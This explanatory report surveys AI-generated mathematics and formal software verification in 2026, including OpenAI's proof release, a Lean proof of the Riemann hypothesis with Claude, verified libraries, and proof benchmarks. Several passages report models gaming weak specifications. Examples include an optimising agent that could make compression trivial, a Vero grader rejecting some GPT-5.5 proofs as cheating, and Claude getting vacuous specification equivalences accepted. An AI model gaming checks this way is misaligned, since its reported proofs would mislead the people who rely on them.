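On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased internal model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that this costs $100 to $1,000.

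OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved, and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions amount to about 6% of the problems the model tried, a remarkably high success rate for open research problems.

The release included the first proof of a zero-free strip for the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and under the Riemann hypothesis the real part is always exactly 1/2. Mathematicians could previously rule out zeros only in regions at the edges of this range that become narrower as the imaginary part grows. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. It follows that the standard estimate for the number of primes below x is wrong by at most about x^(7/8). This result did not come from the usual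 single prompt, and a person edited the paper for readability. The proof is fully formalised in Lean.

Another paper settles Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether one algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists for whole-number solutions. They could not extend this result to fractions because they had no suitably simple way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof does not need such a definition. It relies on two other new papers from the same release, so an error in either would undermine it. Other papers listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) concern the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems, and the number of colours needed to colour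 the plane.

People chose the problems and wrote the prompts, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders cannot tell how much guidance the model received on the rest. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to publish this information and to stop testing hard problems on private models, because it feared that the companies would leave other researchers behind.

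Fewer than half of the results came with Lean code. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others. The three withdrawn papers contained a sign error, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that none of them had been formalised. Repairs are normal in research mathematics, as Leech and colleagues point out, but a proof checker catches mistakes such as sign errors.

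### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. There are 2ⁿ possible settings, so trying them all takes exponential time. Faster methods exist, but the hypothesis was that every method needs at least cⁿ steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed c greater than 1.

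Refuting the hypothesis requires an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in a running time of 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. If the power were the square root of n, for example, a problem with 10,000 variables would take 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000. That is still far too many to carry out, so such an algorithm does not make 3-SAT easy, and the question of whether P equals NP remains open. But many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer show that those problems are hard.

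Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, for which an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic reports that Claude was earlier asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and produced only a partial result about the zeta function. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined that result, and Claude formalised it in Lean with another employee.

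On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, produced over months of work with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises coverage by Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who contrasts this with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's papers. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. It reduces the possible error in estimating the number of primes below x from about x^(7/8) to about the square root of x. For x = 10^16, ignoring smaller factors, the error falls from 10^14 to 10^8.

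The approach adapts an argument by Stepanov that proves a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method bounds the number of points on a curve by constructing a function that is zero at each of them. A function of limited degree can have only so many zeros, which limits the number of points. For a strong bound, the zeros must have high multiplicity, meaning that the function vanishes several times over at each point. The usual test for multiplicity is to differentiate the function, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation.

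Alpöge had recognised a version of Stepanov's method, without multiplicity, in one of OpenAI's arguments. Alpöge also had a way to combine two ideas in a toy version of the problem, and found a similar setting for the real problem. In that setting, a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, could imitate multiplicity. Claude proposed making the chain about √X lifts long for a sum over prime powers up to X. Alpöge credits Claude with most of the technical work from that point on, much of it in an area outside Alpöge's expertise.

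Alpöge and Claude formalised the entire proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge published no ordinary paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, too many for anyone to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

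Much of that length was unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. They also made a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has been using several models to write a guide in the style of classical number theory. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages, but it still assumed thirteen of the main steps.

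### Checking one's own papers

Many mathematicians write papers of 100 pages and worry about mistakes in them. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how language models have helped with this. Mitchell Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who worked with Wiles) took a Lean course in autumn 2025, missed several lectures, and claims to have probably been the worst student in the class. In February 2026 Jaume de Dios Pont, a collaborator who had taught the course, suggested having language models formalise their papers. Within a month they had two joint papers formalised in Lean.

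The model translates the paper's definitions and theorems into Lean and writes the proofs, and the mathematician checks that the translation matches the paper. After about ten hours of classes, Taylor knew enough Lean to do this check. Taylor lets the model write nearly everything when the aim is to find out quickly whether a theorem is correct, but guides the definitions and statements, and leaves the rest to the model, when the aim is to understand how a long proof or a whole field fits together. Taylor still thinks people learn the most about a theorem by formalising it themselves to Mathlib's standard.

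Taylor also uses Lean before a paper is finished. A long paper on partial differential equations typically has five or six largely separate parts, such as the linear theory and the energy estimates, which must fit together at the end. A mistake in one can spoil the whole paper, so Taylor has each part verified as a checkpoint. Once the linear theory has passed, for example, an author can try something riskier in the energy estimates without worrying that the linear theory is wrong.

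In February the models wrote extremely poor code and verifying a paper in Lean was difficult, but both the code and the process have improved a great deal since. More than a dozen people in Taylor's research community have now used models to verify papers in Lean. One of them, Lukas Liehr, had never used Lean before March and has since produced several million lines of code. Another, David Muñoz-Lahoz, used models to build a shared library for their field, the theory of Banach lattices, and had the core results in it within two months. Later papers can cite those results as they would cite Mathlib.

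## What has this achieved in real software?

Programmers wrote most of the software in daily use without any thought of proving it correct. During 2026, language models began to prove properties of this software, including file parsers, the encryption code of the messaging app Signal and parts of Python. Some proofs show only that a program never crashes, while others show that it does exactly what a complete specification requires.

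### 123 open-source libraries

The largest project came from Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Because AI can now find and exploit bugs easily, the researchers wanted a way to show that none of a given kind are left.

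A proof needs a specification, and the researchers took theirs from fuzz tests. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. All 123 libraries take part in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that does this for open-source projects. Each has at least one small test program that accepts arbitrary bytes and passes them to the library. For an imaginary library that reads images, it might be:

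```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    image *img = decode_image(data, size);
    if (img != NULL) {
        assert(img->width <= MAX_WIDTH);
        free_image(img);
    }
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with different bytes. If the decoder crashes or the assertion fails, the fuzzer saves the input for the maintainers.

A fuzz test becomes a specification if it requires a clean run on every input, not just those the fuzzer tries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 compiled test programs exit normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, for any input under 64 MB. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

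The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design. A model of the processor, written in Rocq, describes what each instruction does to the registers and memory. Suppose the image decoder reads a length from the file and copies that many bytes into a 16-byte buffer. The proof has to show that every write lands inside the buffer. If the code first checks that the length is at most 16, the proof can use that fact and be completed. If the programmer forgot the check, the proof gets stuck because nothing establishes the goal "length ≤ 16". A file that gives a length of 17 would then make the code write past the end of the buffer, so the stuck proof has exposed a bug.

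During Anthropic's work on formally verifying existing software, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, and is now in the public list of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-56132. Others were logic errors.

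### What the 123-library proofs cost and cover

The work took a few weeks. Reports differ on how much proof it produced. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and OpenNET both give 180 million lines of Rocq, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, credits Claude with a billion lines for the same project. The smaller figure fits better with the proof length reported for a single program. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, and 239 programs of that size would need about 143 million lines. A billion lines would average more than 4 million per program. The larger figure may include failed attempts or discarded proofs, but 180 million is the better estimate for the finished proofs.

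Even the smaller figure works out to about 33 lines of proof for each machine instruction, and a line of C usually compiles to several instructions. seL4's human authors needed about 23 lines of proof per line of C, and proved a much stronger property. Claude's proofs are therefore far more verbose than those of human experts, though this matters less when nobody has to write them by hand.

The guarantee has several limits:

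- It covers only the code that a test program can reach. A library function that no fuzz test calls could still contain a buffer overflow.
- The model assumes a single thread, a fixed memory budget, a particular description of how Linux behaves, and a program with all its libraries built in. Bugs that involve several threads, libraries loaded at run time or faulty hardware are outside it.
- Some programs passed only after Claude had patched them. For those, the guarantee applies to the patched version, which is not what users have until the maintainers adopt the patch.
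- Claude could not prove the property for every program it tried. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the unproved ones, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes.

Verifying compiled RISC-V code means that nobody has to trust the compiler or rewrite old C code in a language designed for verification. But most servers and laptops have x86 or ARM processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions. A memory error in the C source would usually appear in every compiled version, so a RISC-V proof is good evidence about the x86 version of a library, but not a proof of it.

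A week later, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 announced a first result for x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about the whole run of a Linux program, including the standard C library built into it. Zellic believes it is the first published proof of its kind. Human experts guided the language models, and the x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V. So far Zellic and V12 have one result and a plan to scale up, whereas the RISC-V project covered 239 programs.

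### From "never crashes" to "does the right thing"

A program can avoid crashing and still give wrong answers. For example, an image decoder that rejected every file would satisfy the specification above, so Anthropic and Theorem also tried two stronger ones.

Claude produced a machine-checked proof that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the public document that defines the zlib format for compressed data. This was possible because RFC 1950 already described the format precisely, though it was written long before anyone thought of using it for such a proof.

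Python has no such description. It has a reference manual, but in practice the language is whatever CPython, the standard interpreter, does. For the second project, the researchers had Claude write a new interpreter in Rust for part of the language, and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal account of CPython's behaviour. To compare it with CPython, they ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 programs that differed all involved known edge cases. The proof covers every program in the chosen part of Python, but the claim that the formal account matches CPython still depends on testing.

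In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate functions from CPython, the existing Python interpreter, into Lean line by line. One function counts the numbers in a range such as 0, 3, 6, 9. Its translation reproduces the way C's arithmetic wraps around at 2^64, because Lean's unlimited integers would hide errors caused by this wraparound. Each translation has to match real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before an agent tries to prove anything about it, and a second agent then reviews the work.

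By 9 November, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. The theorems are about the Lean copies, so if the tests missed a difference, a theorem could be true of the copy but false of Python. This matters less for finding bugs, since anyone can check a suspected bug by running real Python. The project produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for errors that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) mentions 16 sets of fixes that came from formalising Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK.

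### Reproving seL4

The proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years and establishes much more than the absence of crashes. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses that proof to test how much of the proof-writing a model could take over.

In seL4, capabilities are tokens that control which program may access what. A typical theorem from the project is that if the kernel's memory contains no dangling pointers (references to things that no longer exist), swapping two valid capabilities does not create any. The human proof has three steps. It unfolds the definition of the swap, then applies `wp`, a tactic made for this kind of proof that works backwards from the desired result to what must be true beforehand, and finally alternates `wp` with simplification until nothing is left to prove.

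He and colleagues gave this theorem to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, two leading models of late 2025. Both identified seL4 as its source, but they misused `wp` and cited lemmas that do not exist. Several rounds of error messages did not help. The task is difficult because seL4 has its own tactics and thousands of its own lemmas.

Their own system uses the kind of tree search that GPT-f introduced, one tactic at a time. It relies on much smaller models, with 1.7 or 7 billion parameters, and lets Isabelle's existing tools do a large share of the work:

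1. When Isabelle rejects a step that the model proposed, fixed rules try to rescue it. They may keep the lemmas and try other common tactics, or keep the tactic and replace a lemma with a similar one that exists.
2. Two tools, Nitpick and QuickCheck, look for counterexamples to the new goals, and the system discards any goal they show to be false.
3. The system ranks the remaining goals by how probable the model considered the steps that led to them, and continues from the best one.
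4. If the search fails, Sledgehammer, a tool that looks through the library for relevant lemmas and calls automatic provers, tries to finish the proof.

The repair rules use attempts that are partly right. On the capability theorem, for example, a model might name the correct definition but pair it with a tactic that does not apply. The search for counterexamples is necessary because a valid step can leave a false goal. For example, proving that x is less than 5 is enough to prove that x is less than 10, but if x is 7, the new goal is false and trying to prove it wastes time.

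He and colleagues trained the models on seL4's proofs. The project has only about 20,000 theorems, which is very little training data, so they replayed each proof and recorded the goal before every step. A five-step proof therefore provides five training examples.

FVEL is a collection of theorems taken from seL4. The models originally trained for FVEL proved 88 of its 1,077 test theorems, about 8%. The best version of a newer system proved 77.6%, including many more proofs with several steps. When human experts worked with the system, it reduced their proof-writing effort by an average of 71.1%.

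The system failed to prove more than a fifth of the theorems. It also had a considerable advantage over the original seL4 team, because it started with correctly stated theorems, definitions and supporting lemmas. The benchmark also supplies the invariants, which took up much of the team's time. The 77.6% success rate therefore does not mean that the system could have saved 77.6% of the 20 person-years. It might do worse on a new part of the kernel, where there are often no similar earlier proofs.

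### lean-zip and safe optimisation

lean-zip is a version of the zlib compression library written in Lean, with a proof that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original. In simplified form, the theorem is:

```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (h : data.size < limit) :
    decompress (compress data) = .ok data
```

For any data below a size limit, decompressing the compressed version succeeds (`.ok`) and returns the same data. This round-trip property is stronger than the absence of crashes, since a compressor that lost a single byte without crashing would violate it.

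The theorem leaves much of the compressor's design open. This kind of compression replaces repeated text with references to earlier text, so "abcabcabcabc" might become "abc, then go back 3 and copy 9". There are usually many ways to choose the references, and most of the work in a good compressor goes into finding long repetitions quickly.

Suppose the first version of the compressor compares the current position with every earlier one, which is simple but slow. An agent could speed it up with a table that records where each sequence of three bytes last occurred. Changes like this make reviewers nervous because, if the table is slightly out of date, one file in a million may come back corrupted, and the tests may never include that file. With the theorem in place, the agent has to prove again that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. If the new version can lose data, no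 such proof exists and the build fails.

The agent can also take a shortcut by proving that the fast function always returns the same output as the slow one. Every theorem about the slow function then applies to the fast one as well. Lean's compiler can use such a proof to substitute the fast function automatically, so developers can keep a simple version for proofs and run a complicated one. Because the outputs must be identical, this method can't improve the compression itself.

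An agent can therefore try hundreds of optimisations unsupervised and keep the ones that pass the proof check and run faster. Nobody has to read the new code to find out whether it loses data. But proving that decompression recovers the original input is not enough on its own. If the agent may change both functions, it can make each return its input untouched. The theorem still holds and the program runs extremely fast, but it no longer compresses anything. Developers can prevent this by leaving the decompressor unchanged or by proving that it follows the published format, as Claude did for the Linux kernel's zlib. They also have to measure the size of the output, which the theorem does not cover.

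The guarantee is also limited to the Lean code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing lean-zip revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

### Signal and Harmonic

Signal Shot is a project to verify a major application end to end. In August, *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) cited it as a sign of the new enthusiasm for verification and described it as still under way.

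Google DeepMind has since published finished proofs of key security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's encryption protocol (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). One agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and a team of other agents then worked on the proofs without supervision. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. As in the Anthropic project, the proofs are about machine code, in this case for 64-bit ARM processors, which are used in nearly all phones.

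The proofs cover forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a phone's current keys still cannot read older messages. They also cover post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after such a theft, as well as authentication and the secrecy of the initial handshake, in which two phones agree on their first shared key. Cryptographers had long proved properties like these for protocols on paper, where programming mistakes cannot affect them. These proofs are the first to connect such properties to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

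The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The result depends on another 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the processor model and are about three times the length of seL4's C code. The proofs do not cover the rest of the Signal app, such as its screens and message storage, so an end-to-end verification would need a good deal more.

Harmonic, a start-up known for its mathematical prover Aristotle, now also offers to verify C programs and hardware designs. Keles lists this among the first signs that such companies can earn money from software as well as prove theorems. As evidence, Keles links to Aristotle's product documentation, which shows that Harmonic offers the service but is less informative than a published proof about a named program or chip.

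### How strong are these guarantees?

The strongest kind of result is full functional correctness, meaning that a program does everything its specification requires. Zoe Paraskevopoulou recently used Claude Code to prove this for one step of CertiRocq, a verified compiler for Rocq's own language. The step gives every intermediate result a name, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let y be g(x), then compute f(y)". She proved that the program behaves the same way before and after this change.

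Paraskevopoulou guided the work but wrote none of the proof, which has about 6,000 lines and took 94.5 hours. Human experts had needed several months for a closely related step. The comparison is a little unfair to them because Claude used their proof as a template, but the two steps differ in important technical ways, so Claude could not simply copy the argument.

One way to compare these properties is to ask what sort of bad program would still satisfy them:

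| Case | Property proved | Code the proof is about | Bad program that would still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 libraries | No crash, memory error or failed assertion | RISC-V machine code | A parser that rejects every file |
| lean-zip | Decompressing returns the original data | Lean program | A compressor that never makes anything smaller |
| CertiRocq step | The program's behaviour stays the same | Rocq program | A correct compiler step that takes hours to run |

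The libsignal proofs do not fit neatly into this order, because secrecy is a much more demanding property than the absence of crashes but covers only part of what a messaging program should do.

Stronger properties also take people more work to specify. The 123-library project could cover so many programs because their maintainers had already written the fuzz tests, and the same statement about crashes applied to all of them. A round-trip theorem is nearly as easy to state, but it applies only to paired programs, such as a compressor and a decompressor. Full correctness requires a description of everything the program should do. The compiler step already had one, because the original program determines how the new one should behave. Most software, such as a web shop or a payroll system, has no such description, so someone would have to write it first.

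## How well do models score on proof benchmarks, and what do the scores show?

A proof benchmark is a fixed set of problems that different systems can attempt under the same rules, and a proof checker marks the answers. By October 2026 the best systems scored nearly perfectly on most of the established ones. They did considerably worse when they had to verify a whole repository or write the specification themselves.

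### One item and four tasks

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, illustrate their benchmark with a small bank ledger. In simplified form, one item looks like this:

```
theorem new_account_is_empty (id : AccountId) (l : Ledger)
    (h : accountExists id l = false) :
    getBalance id (createAccount id l) = some 0 := by
  sorry
```

If the ledger has no account with a given id, creating that account gives it a balance of zero. To get any credit, the model must replace `sorry` with a complete proof that Lean accepts, without changing the statement.

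How hard this is depends on what else the benchmark supplies. There are four common tasks:

1. The model proves a given statement. In mathematics benchmarks this is usually the whole task.
2. The model proves given code correct. Here the benchmark would supply `createAccount` and the other functions, and the model would prove the theorem about them.
3. The model writes the code as well as the proof, which researchers call vericoding. It can choose a version of `createAccount` that is easy to reason about.
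4. The model also writes the specification, starting from a description in English such as "new accounts start empty".

Only the last task requires the model to work out what the program should do. The theorem above would also hold for a `createAccount` that emptied every other account in the bank. A model that used this theorem as its whole specification could get such a program accepted.

### Nearly perfect scores

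The strongest broad set of results comes from Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*. Their system, EasyProver, runs an off-the-shelf Claude Fable 5 that can delegate parts of a proof to further agents. In October 2026 they reported:

| Benchmark | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | University competition problems | 669 of 672 proved |
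| 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | That year's problems, in Lean | 6 of 6 proved |
| NTP4VC | Verification conditions from industrial software | 597 of 600 resolved |
| VERINA | Small programs with specifications | 189 of 189 resolved |
| AlgoVeri | Classical algorithms with specifications | 77 of 77 resolved |

"Resolved" means that Lean accepted a proof of either the statement or its negation.

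The NTP4VC result shows how quickly this has changed. The benchmark's conditions come from Frama-C, which generated the C goals described earlier, and Why3, a similar tool. When *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (2026) introduced the benchmark in January, the strongest specialised prover solved 2.08% of the conditions on the first attempt.

Anthropic has not published Fable 5's training cutoff, so its training data may include ordinary written solutions to some of the competition problems. The proofs would still be correct, but the scores would be a weaker guide to performance on new problems. Ganguly and colleagues did not test Fable 5 with Lean alone, so their results do not show how much EasyProver's design contributed.

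Other evidence suggests that the newest models need little help on problems of this size. Vals AI's *ProofBench* has 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level, with formal statements written by Lean experts. A model gets a search tool, a way to run Lean code, and at most 40 turns. One problem is to prove that there is a bounded, continuous function on the positive numbers that tends to zero so slowly that no positive power of it has a finite integral. One accepted proof used 1/log(x + 2) and took 66 lines. By 29 October, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 had each proved all 100 problems, Sonnet at an average cost of $0.56 per problem.

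### When the statement is false

Some benchmark items are false as written, so nobody can prove them. If a score counts only proofs, these items keep it below 100%, and a system that correctly recognises a false statement gets the same mark as one that returns no answer. Counting refutations as well fixes both problems, and a refutation is no easier to fake than a proof, because Lean has to accept a proof of the negation.

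In 2025 Harmonic's system proved 160 of the 189 statements in the VERINA benchmark and refuted another 23. Because the refuted statements are false, even a perfect prover could have proved at most 166, or 88%. If the fault is in the supplied program, a model that writes its own can still succeed, as Maestro's agents did on all 189 tasks.

EasyProver refuted nine of the NTP4VC conditions. Each could be false because of a bug in the industrial code, a missing annotation, or a mistake in the translation to Lean, and someone would have to look at the original project to find out which.

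Refutations also miss formal statements that are true but differ from the intended ones. Logical Intelligence, the start-up behind *Aleph prover*, reported in August 2026 that its system had solved all 672 PutnamBench problems, which people had translated by hand over several years. The system also had access to the English versions, and it found that 28 of the formal statements (about 4%) did not match them. The official dataset now includes all 28 corrections.

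Vero, a benchmark by Ye and colleagues, lets an agent submit a proof that the supplied code violates its specifications, that no program could satisfy a particular specification, or that several specifications contradict one another. During the benchmark's preparation, such proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

### AEGIS

With little room left for improvement on the older benchmarks, Ganguly and colleagues built a harder one, AEGIS. A model wrote Rust solutions to programming puzzles from the website LeetCode, and a tool named Aeneas translated them into Lean. For 2,045 of the 2,356 puzzles, the Lean program's output matched the Rust program's on every test. Another agent then wrote 11,533 candidate specifications for these programs.

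The translation makes the proofs hard because it produces programs with machine integers that can overflow and loops that change arrays in place. Nearly every addition or array access might fail, so the proof has to rule out each failure, even where it has no bearing on the answer.

One program sorts the numbers at even positions in ascending order and those at odd positions in descending order. The theorem about it is only that the program finishes without an error and returns as many numbers as it received, so a program that returned its input unsorted would also satisfy it. The program's 67 lines of Rust became 281 lines of Lean, and the accepted proof file has 336 lines.

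EasyProver proved 1,054 (52.7%) of a sample of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes allowed for each. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts, which set out what a program requires and guarantees. Its success rate fell from 66.7% on puzzles that LeetCode rates easy to 37.6% on those it rates hard. For example, EasyProver failed to prove that a 66-line merge sort with eight loops always finishes without an error.

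The true success rate may be higher than 52.7%. A model wrote the statements, and a quick automatic search for counterexamples removed only the false ones that were easy to refute. EasyProver neither proved nor refuted 943 of the remaining statements, and nobody knows how many of them are true.

### Vero: whole repositories

AEGIS programs are short and independent. In Vero, an agent has to verify a whole repository, where one function's proof may depend on facts about several others. To build Vero, Ye and colleagues translated parts of 43 real projects into Lean. Thirteen came from code that people had already specified in Dafny, Verus or Rocq, and 30 came from popular Python libraries. Together they have 743 functions and 2,705 specifications.

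In the main version of the task, the agent writes both the functions and the proofs. In the other, the benchmark supplies the functions. An agent solves a repository only by proving every specification in it, since the one left unproved may be the one that the code violates. Each agent had 90 minutes per repository. The results, from August 2026, were:

| Model | Code and proofs (of 43) | Proofs only (of 43) |
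|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning effort | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

Ten repositories defeated every model in both versions.

The strict scoring explains part of this. GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort proved 87.3% of the individual specifications when it also wrote the code. But its failures were rarely near misses. Of the 16 repositories it left unfinished, nine had more than ten specifications left to prove.

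The remaining specifications in a repository often depended on the same missing invariant. In the bank example, this might be that no two accounts share an id. An agent that works on each specification separately has to rediscover the invariant each time or get stuck. Successful agents proved it once as a lemma and reused it. Helper lemmas made up roughly 70% of the proof text in the repositories they completed. When agents wrote their own code, they proved 84% of the specifications that needed no helper lemma in a reference solution, but 51% of those that needed a chain of four or more.

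The models also failed in different ways. About 78% of the specifications that the two Claude models left unproved had no attempted proof, and both models were still writing when time ran out. GPT-5.5 usually reached the hard specifications. A third of its remaining failures were build errors, and the grader rejected another 14% as cheating.

Agents sometimes proved more when they wrote the code themselves. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one and proved all 250 specifications. The same agents had proved 201 with the original algorithms. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient, which the specifications allowed.

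These models are no longer the best available. On ProofBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% and its later GPT-6.1 Sol scored 99%, so a new run of Vero would probably give higher scores.

### SWE-Proof: fixing real bugs

In Vero, people have already decided what the code should do, but a programmer usually starts from something much vaguer, such as a bug report. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses the 500 real issues in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents on Python projects. In the original test, an agent reads the issue and changes the repository, and hidden tests check whether the change works. *SWE-PROOF* adds a formal specification, a verified version of the fix and a proof to every issue.

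In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires a box that contains every point of the plot and has at least one point on each of its four sides. Without the second condition, an enormous box would pass.

The agent writes its fix twice, once in a language that the verification tool can check and once as a change to the Python repository. The proof applies only to the first version, and three model-based judges compare the two. Axioms stand in for the existing functions that the fix calls, after tests on random inputs have found no violations.

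Ma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 with three verification tools, one of them Lean. The ranges below cover all three:

| Help the agent received | Issues that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| A verification tool, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verification tool and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |

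The 85% pass rate in the first row is too high. Ma and colleagues had other models look for inputs on which an accepted patch behaved differently from the official fix. They found such inputs for 134 of the 425 accepted patches, which lowered the pass rate to 58.2%.

Giving the agent a correct specification helped a great deal, and only part of the benefit came from showing it where to look. Having the agent write its own specification did not help at all, although it could usually prove its code correct against that specification. When Ma and colleagues had the agent write specifications as a separate task, only 46% to 61% passed an audit, depending on the tool.

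The most common fault, found in 37% to 52% of specifications, was leaving out part of the required behaviour. A fix often involves several functions, and the agent would describe some correctly but omit the others, so an accepted proof did not show that the omitted functions were correct. Among specifications for issues the agent failed to resolve, 92% failed the audit, compared with 51% of the rest. The auditors were also language models, so these figures are less certain than a count of accepted proofs.

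Some programming work does not fit this method. Ma and colleagues converted 242 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection. In 22 of the remaining 24, the change had no effect that a specification of inputs and outputs could capture. Most of these changes only renamed or moved code.

### The CLEVER audit

CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark, grades specifications more strictly, without relying on a model to judge them. Each of its 161 small programming problems has an English description and a reference specification written by a person. The model must write its own specification from the description and prove in Lean that it is equivalent to the reference specification. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference specification. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed one of the 161 problems.

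In an audit that first appeared in May 2026, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found that much of this difficulty came from the benchmark. They ran coding agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on every problem. Claude produced a valid specification for 159 problems, by the audit's judgement, but could prove only 67 equivalent to the reference. The audit found three kinds of fault:

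- In 80 problems the reference was arguably wrong. A common mistake was to write "and" where the author meant "if … then". For example, "the list is non-empty and the result is its largest element" is impossible to satisfy when the list is empty.
- In 13 problems the reference was sound, but the description had another reasonable reading. If the English does not cover the empty list, two people may choose different results for it, and their specifications are then not equivalent.
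- Four problems were infeasible for other reasons. Two of them depended on conjectures that were open at the time.

The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. They did not review the 159 specifications, whose validity rests on the agents' verdicts and an inspection by Sosso and colleagues, so that count is less certain. Asking Claude for several readings of the same description barely helped. Claude wrote 290 candidates for 105 problems and matched the reference on only 11.

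The scoring could also be too lenient. It counts two specifications as equivalent if every program that meets one also meets the other. Any two specifications that no program can meet therefore count as equivalent, and Claude got two such equivalences accepted.

Under CLEVER's own rules, Claude completed 59 of the 161 problems from description to verified program. It completed 151 of 157 when Sosso and colleagues left out the infeasible problems and accepted any valid specification. They propose several changes for future benchmarks:

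- Authors should check reference specifications for common Lean mistakes before release, using random tests and a model as a reviewer.
- They should remove ambiguities from the English description before scoring anyone's reading of it.
- An equivalence proof should compare the specifications input by input, or come with a program that provably meets each one.
- Where such a proof is impractical, model-based judges should work alongside automatic tests.

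Once the scoring is reliable, they recommend moving on to larger tasks, such as whole repositories.

### What a high score supports

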